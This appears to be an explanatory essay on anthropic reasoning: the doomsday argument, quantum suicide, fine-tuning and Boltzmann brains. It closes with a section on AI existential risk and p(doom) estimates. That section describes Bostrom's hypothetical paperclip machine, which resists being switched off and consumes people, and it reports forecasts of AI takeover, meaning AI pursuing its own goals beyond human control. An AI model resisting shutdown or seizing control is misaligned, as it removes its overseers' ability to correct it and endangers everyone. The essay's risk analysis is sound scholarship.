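The denominator is there because life must have started before anyone could look back at it, however unlikely it was to start. The likelihood peaks at about 0.74 when λ is 2 and approaches 0.22 as λ goes to zero. The early start therefore favours the best-fitting rate over extreme rarity by only about 3.3 to 1.

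### Gott on colonising the Galaxy

Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, answers Fermi's question without invoking a filter. He starts from the fact that you are still on your home planet. If you are not special, a significant fraction of all intelligent observers must also be on theirs, which he says explains why aliens have not colonised us. He puts our own chance of colonising the whole Galaxy at about one in a billion, because colonisation would multiply our population by roughly a billion, which would place you among the first billionth of all humans. His 1/(1 + Y) formula gives the same figure when Y is a billion.

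Poundstone includes Gott's estimate in the book, according to David Wineberg's reader review on Goodreads. Science Frontiers quotes a related forecast by Gott that we should not expect to see a "Dyson sphere civilization", one that captures the whole output of its star, in our Galaxy. Gott wants a self-supporting colony on Mars soon, as insurance against a disaster on Earth, because by the same reasoning our ability to reach space may not last long.

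The extra premise is that humans, aliens and colonists all belong to one reference class. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki showed where this can lead with an example described in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017). In it, biochemists calculate an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in Jupiter's atmosphere. Under self-sampling, the fact that you are human counts as evidence, as it did with Olum's chimpanzees. It makes it more than 99 percent likely that Jupiter is uninhabited, although nobody has looked. The self-indication assumption would restore even odds, but it would also cancel Gott's argument against colonisation.

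### Many-worlds and quantum suicide

Quantum mechanics describes a particle as a combination of possible states, but a measurement shows only one result. The physicist Hugh Everett proposed the many-worlds interpretation in 1957. In this interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in a separate branch of reality with its own copy of the observer. According to its blurb, Poundstone's book gives odds on whether this is correct, but Leon does not report any.

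In the quantum suicide thought experiment, an experimenter repeatedly measures a particle, with two equally likely results. One result fires a gun at her and the other leaves her unharmed. Baumann and Rolandi (2026) explain in *Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP* that, under the many-worlds interpretation, she is always alive in some branch, so subjectively she always survives. In the paper, dated 1 April, they jokingly propose solving hard computing problems by staking the lives of all observers on the interpretation being right.

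If only one world exists, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten rounds. If many-worlds made her survival certain, living through them would favour many-worlds by 1,024 to 1. This assumes that she may ignore the branches where she dies. If she counts them, the branches where she lives have only 1/1,024 of the total weight that quantum mechanics assigns, the same as her chance of survival in a single world. Her colleagues should then expect to find her dead, and her survival would not be evidence for or against many-worlds.

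Everett seems to have accepted the premise. A biography quoted in *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023) reports that he "firmly believed" his theory guaranteed him immortality. The paper adds that most modern discussions, including those by believers in many-worlds, reject the idea.

*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) considers a less dangerous source of evidence, the existence of life. Suppose life is so rare that a history like ours has only a 1 percent chance of containing any. Life's existence is then surprising if only one history is real, but if a great many are real, some are bound to contain life. About 99.5 percent of those with life will contain just one independent origin, so we would expect to exist and to find no neighbours. But the paper cautions that we may have found none because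 technological civilisations are scarce or our searches are limited, in which case microbes could still be common.

### Fine-tuning and the multiverse

Several constants of physics seem to lie in narrow ranges that allow life. If dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of space, were much stronger, matter would have dispersed before galaxies could form. A StoryGraph reviewer, lahosken, says the book takes this as a hint that our universe is part of a multiverse. If there are enough universes with different constants, some will allow life, and observers can exist only in those.

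The fact that we could only have observed a universe that allows life does not fully explain why ours does. John Leslie compared this to facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen who all miss. You could not wonder about it if they had hit you, but you would still want to know why they missed. The explanation also needs the premise that many universes exist and that their constants vary. If one universe in a million allows life, a single universe will probably be barren, but a set of ten million has a 99.995 percent chance of including at least one that allows life.

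The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that similar reasoning misleads gamblers. A visitor who walks into a casino and sees a double six should not conclude that the dice have been rolling all night, because earlier rolls do not make this one any likelier to be a double six. Likewise, the existence of other universes does not make this one any likelier to allow life. Defenders reply that we are like a visitor whom the staff let in only after a double six, who does have evidence of many rolls. The two sides disagree about whether the evidence is that this universe allows life, as Hacking holds, or that some universe does.

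### Boltzmann brains

The physicist Sean Carroll notes a "family resemblance" between the doomsday argument and the way many cosmologists judge theories of the universe in his introduction to *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, an episode of his podcast published by Preposterous Universe. These cosmologists distrust any theory on which observers like us would be extremely unusual, and Boltzmann brains are the hardest case for that way of thinking.

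Boltzmann brains are named after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who wondered whether our orderly world was a chance fluctuation in a universe otherwise in equilibrium. Small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones, so a single brain with false memories is far more likely to form by chance than a whole planet of people with a real history.

Carroll estimates that such brains would form at a rate of about e^(−10^66), a number so small that the choice of units makes no difference. A universe that lasted only as long as ours has so far would contain practically none. A universe that lasted e^(10^122) seconds would contain about e^(10^122) of them, compared with at most 10^124 ordinary observers. The leading cosmological model arguably describes such a universe, because constant dark energy would make space expand forever and keep it very slightly warm.

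If you treat yourself as a random observer in that universe, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. Carroll thinks physicists are too quick when they reject the theory, as they often do, because we are obviously not Boltzmann brains. You can check that your surroundings are orderly, but in such a universe most observers who remember making that check are fluctuations too.

Carroll, following Neal, suggests comparing yourself only with observers who have exactly your data. This avoids absurd conclusions about Jupiter but does not solve the Boltzmann brain problem. It would also remove the doomsday shift, because nobody with a different birth rank has your data.

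Carroll rejects theories dominated by Boltzmann brains because they are "cognitively unstable". If you believed one, you would have to conclude that your knowledge of physics had probably fluctuated into your head, and you would lose your reasons for believing the theory. He therefore gives such theories a prior probability of zero or close to it.

Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, find that the standard argument that you are a Boltzmann brain is circular. We know the laws of physics only from records of past observations. The argument uses those laws to show that the records are probably false, but without reliable records there is no reason to believe the laws. They add that this doesn't prove you are not a Boltzmann brain, and that some variants of the hypothesis avoid the contradiction.

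The problem may also have a physical solution. Carroll, Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack argue that empty space would settle into a quantum state that never changes, so nothing would fluctuate and no brains would form. Other physicists dispute their account of what happens in such a state. Alternatively, the present state of empty space could decay before brains form. Carroll calculates that even if this happened fast enough to solve the problem, the decay would have only about a one in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth in any one century.

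A few authors instead question the use of typicality. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) points out that even if Boltzmann brains far outnumber ordinary observers, concluding that one should expect to be a Boltzmann brain requires a separate principle, which cosmology does not supply. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the number of Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a cosmological model. It argues that an observer with no prior preference among patterns would have to suspect being a Boltzmann brain even in a universe without any, and that an observer whose prior favours simple patterns would still expect an orderly world even in a universe full of them.

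McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a more radical version of this answer in *Realism about the external world*. Markus Müller holds that what you will experience next depends on the information in your present state, not on which of many physical copies you are. Kelvin McQueen, who believes that observers belong to an external physical world, objects to that framework and to its treatment of Boltzmann brains. Müller developed the theory further in response, and the two leave readers to judge whether he has met the objections.

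## Artificial intelligence and other threats to survival

According to Leon, Poundstone describes people who see artificial intelligence as something to fear, people who don't, and a more balanced group that includes Bostrom. Leon names nobody else, so it is unclear whose arguments Poundstone uses on either side.

### Superintelligence and its sceptics

The best-known case for alarm is in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Though a "dense meditation", it became a Times best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would try to stop anyone switching it off, because that would end production, and it would eventually try to use the atoms in our bodies as raw material. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial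 Intelligence a Threat?*, explains that Bostrom created the example to show why it is wrong to picture superintelligence as a very clever math nerd. Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and warned that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

Sceptics find the paperclip machine an odd mixture of genius and stupidity. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that a system clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to know what its owners meant. He also sees no reason why intelligence should bring a desire for power, which people have because they evolved. Bostrom answers that understanding a wish is different from sharing it, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, agrees that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things" (quoted in Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).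 This meets Pinker's objection but leaves open how likely anyone is to build a machine with the wrong goals.

The middle position is that superintelligence could be disastrous but need not be, and that we should prepare for it early. Bostrom belongs there despite his paperclip thought experiment, since Poundstone reports that he puts the probability of humanity's long-term survival at three in four. In a NetGalley review, David Wineberg gives a darker impression of the book. He writes that Poundstone gives AI "a particular thrashing" and concludes that it could push people aside as redundant. It is hard to tell how much of that is Poundstone's opinion and how much is Wineberg's.

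The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that he and von Neumann had discussed accelerating technology and an approaching "singularity" in human history. Poundstone calls this "the ultimate black swan event", which nobody could predict from anything that came before, and adds that it "could be another name for doomsday". However, Poundstone shortens Ulam's sentence. Ulam wrote that "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue", which could equally mean that society would be transformed or that it would end.

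### Forecasts with and without causes

The doomsday argument "doesn't tell what's going to kill us", as Poundstone says in his Vox essay. A risk assessment starts from the possible causes. You estimate the probability p of extinction from each cause over some period and, if the causes are independent, combine them:

P(extinction) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If you give nuclear war a 1 percent chance of ending humanity in the next century, an engineered disease 2 percent and AI 10 percent, the combined chance is 12.7 percent if the risks are independent. Gott's rule gives nearly the same figure without using any of these estimates. At 130 million births a year, the next century will bring 13 billion births, or 0.13 times the number so far. The rule then puts the chance that humanity ends within the century at 0.13/1.13, or 11.5 percent.

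This is why Poundstone, whose list of dangers includes climate change and AI, can call even odds of another 760 years "pretty good". He is surprised at how often the number relieves people, because it seems to put the end beyond their great-grandchildren's lives. Their relief is partly a misunderstanding, since Gott's forecast gives an even chance that the end comes sooner, with the highest risk at the start.

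A list of possible causes of extinction can help people decide what to do, but it leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. A list made in 1900 would have omitted both nuclear weapons and AI. The doomsday argument covers unknown dangers too, but it does not help people choose between a treaty on weapons and a treaty on AI.

### Applying the shift to Bostrom's estimate

Carter and Leslie combine the two methods by using a risk assessment as the prior and then applying the doomsday shift. Bostrom, who Poundstone notes does not think the shift is justified, gives long-term survival a probability of three in four, so his odds of doom against survival are 1 to 3. A thousandfold shift, as in the earlier comparison of 200 billion people with 200 trillion, would change those odds to 1,000 to 3 and raise the probability of doom from 25 percent to 99.7 percent. To end at 25 percent after that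 shift, someone would have to start with a risk of about 1 in 3,000.

The size of the shift depends on how many more people would live if humanity survived.

| Risk before the shift | Long future 10 times as populous | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 34% | 98.1% | 99.998% |
| 25% | 77% | 99.7% | 99.9997% |

By the doomsday argument, the larger the future we might have, the less likely we should think it is. The philosopher Schwarz imagines that we have built a device that will kill everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and secure our survival for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has measured the digit. Ordinary reasoning gives each outcome a 50 percent chance, but shifting the odds a thousandfold toward extinction would make us 99.9 percent sure that the digit is even. If whether we can control superintelligence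 is also an undiscovered fact about the world, the same shift would make us nearly as sure that we can't, before anyone had done the research. Critics will regard that as a reason to reject the shift. A defender can only reply that our birth rank is evidence about anything that affects how many people will live, including physics.

Poundstone ends the book by saying that a long human future is possible but may have to be earned by people who are wiser, kinder, more careful and luckier than before. In his words, "The first rule of defying the odds is to never deny the odds." The shift affects how much such effort can achieve. If careful work on AI halves Bostrom's odds of doom, from 1:3 to 1:6, the chance of survival rises from 75 to 86 percent without the shift, but only from 0.3 to 0.6 percent with it. For tiny risks, by contrast, the shift makes the effort more valuable, by a factor of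 about a thousand when a one-in-a-million risk is halved. Leslie's hope that his argument will make people work harder to prevent extinction therefore makes most sense if the prior risk is small.

### Extinction or the end of the reference class

In the same closing passage, Poundstone describes the singularity as "a boundary of the reference class" and as the end of the world "as we know it". The second phrase restores the words missing from his quotation of Ulam. Such a boundary need not involve any deaths, because Gott's forecast would also come true if our descendants became something other than human.

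Whether an outcome counts as doomsday depends on who belongs to the reference class. People who estimate the risk from AI often define doomsday differently, to include a permanent loss of human control.

| Outcome | Does a class of humans end? | Does a class of humans and conscious successors end? | Is it a catastrophe in the AI-risk sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone, and no machine is conscious | Yes | Yes | Yes |
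| AI kills everyone, and conscious machines remain | Yes | No | Yes |
| People willingly become something else | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| AI takes control, but people go on having children | No | No | Yes |

Including machines does not make the forecast more comforting, because Gott's rule would still give even odds that the class ends within another 100 billion members. If computers could create 100 billion conscious minds in a year, the class would reach that number in one year instead of 760. Very long lives would slow the count, but the forum post *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* sharpens the argument by treating our observations as the random sample. If we count observations, a person who lives for 10,000 years uses up far more of the total than one who lives for 80.

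The physicist Willard Wells is interested in a disaster that kills most people but spares the species. Leon says that Poundstone discusses Wells's view that such a post-apocalyptic future is more likely than total extinction. *Apocalypse When?* (Popescu 2009) reports on a talk in which Wells put humanity's odds of surviving for many centuries at about 7 to 3. Wells thought the future too unpredictable for risk analysis, so he used the survival rates of businesses and stage productions instead. Like humanity, these have no fixed lifespan and can outlive their members.

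Wells gave humanity a half-life of 8.6 billion people-centuries. That is about one century with a little over eight billion people alive, or 8,600 years with 100 million survivors. He argued that a cataclysm would also destroy the technology that makes self-extinction possible, and so would "probably rescue our species". But the calculation assumes that risk falls in proportion to population. A small group of survivors would be more exposed to disease or a bad harvest, and their descendants could rebuild the technology. A graduate student in the audience objected that plenty of other data sets would have contradicted Wells's conclusion.

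### AI risk estimates since 2019

Poundstone may have changed his mind about AI since 2019, but later statements by him are hard to find. Other people have become much more willing to estimate the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often called p(doom). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists about 20 percent for Musk, 10 to 25 percent for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20 percent for Hinton. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

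Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers ranging from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk then put the question to 241 language models, whose median was 10 percent and whose answers were much closer together. The models' agreement is poor evidence about the risk because they probably learned from published human estimates. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

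Some recent warnings concern the next decade. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, in a post that Shendruk (2026) quotes and criticises in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training AI on human ratings and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, began a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". The journalist Paul Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people cannot stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but does not equate takeover with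 extinction.

A week later, speaking as a private citizen, Christiano said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel (2026), who interviewed him for the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, says that without a slowdown, Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. Christiano thinks no single current method has more than a 50% chance of letting us control it.

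Gott's rule gives about a 0.1 percent chance of extinction in the next year and 0.4 percent in the next three. These figures are far below Christiano's, though his also cover outcomes other than extinction. Hubinger's 10 percent is compatible with an even chance that humanity lasts 760 years, if the danger falls after the first ten years and leaves a 56 percent chance of surviving the remaining 750.

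Estimates of p(doom) are hard to compare because their definitions differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* lists 46 percent for Christiano beside other people's estimates of doom. That figure was his 2023 probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. At the time, he put the probability of takeover at only about 20 percent. Shendruk's main objection is that p(doom) figures have no data behind them, and Hinton himself calls them "a wild guess". Carter and Leslie have the same problem, because they need such a guess as a prior.

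### New dangers and past survival

Leon does not report what Poundstone concludes about physics experiments that might destroy the universe. When Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing a new collider in 1999, some people feared that its collisions would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in Nature that the Earth's survival alone is weak evidence of safety, since observers could only be alive on a planet that had survived. They argued instead from the date of the Earth's formation. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind strike a planet less than once in a billion years.

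No comparable natural record exists for superintelligence. Olum's point about new weapons also applies, because our ancestors, who lived without superintelligence, were just as likely to survive whether it is safe or deadly. Gott's rule could use the age of the danger instead of the age of the species, but the answers would differ widely from one danger to another. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years and with ChatGPT for four, so the rule would give even odds of surviving at least another 81 years in the first case and at least another four in the second.

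A defender can reply that the doomsday argument is about where we should expect to find ourselves among all humans, including those not yet born, rather than an extrapolation from our ancestors' good luck, and that new inventions are one way a species might end early. This is a good reply for Carter and Leslie, who can raise the prior probability of early extinction when a new danger appears. It helps Gott less, because his rule can't take the new information into account.

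In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen goes further and treats the apparent importance of our time as evidence. If humanity survives the present dangers and has trillions of descendants, people alive now are among the very few who could have decided whether those descendants would exist. It would be surprising to find ourselves in such an important position, so we should think a long future less likely. Alternatively, we could become less confident that we can affect the long-run future. Anyone who agrees with Christiano that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft would find this alternative hard to accept.
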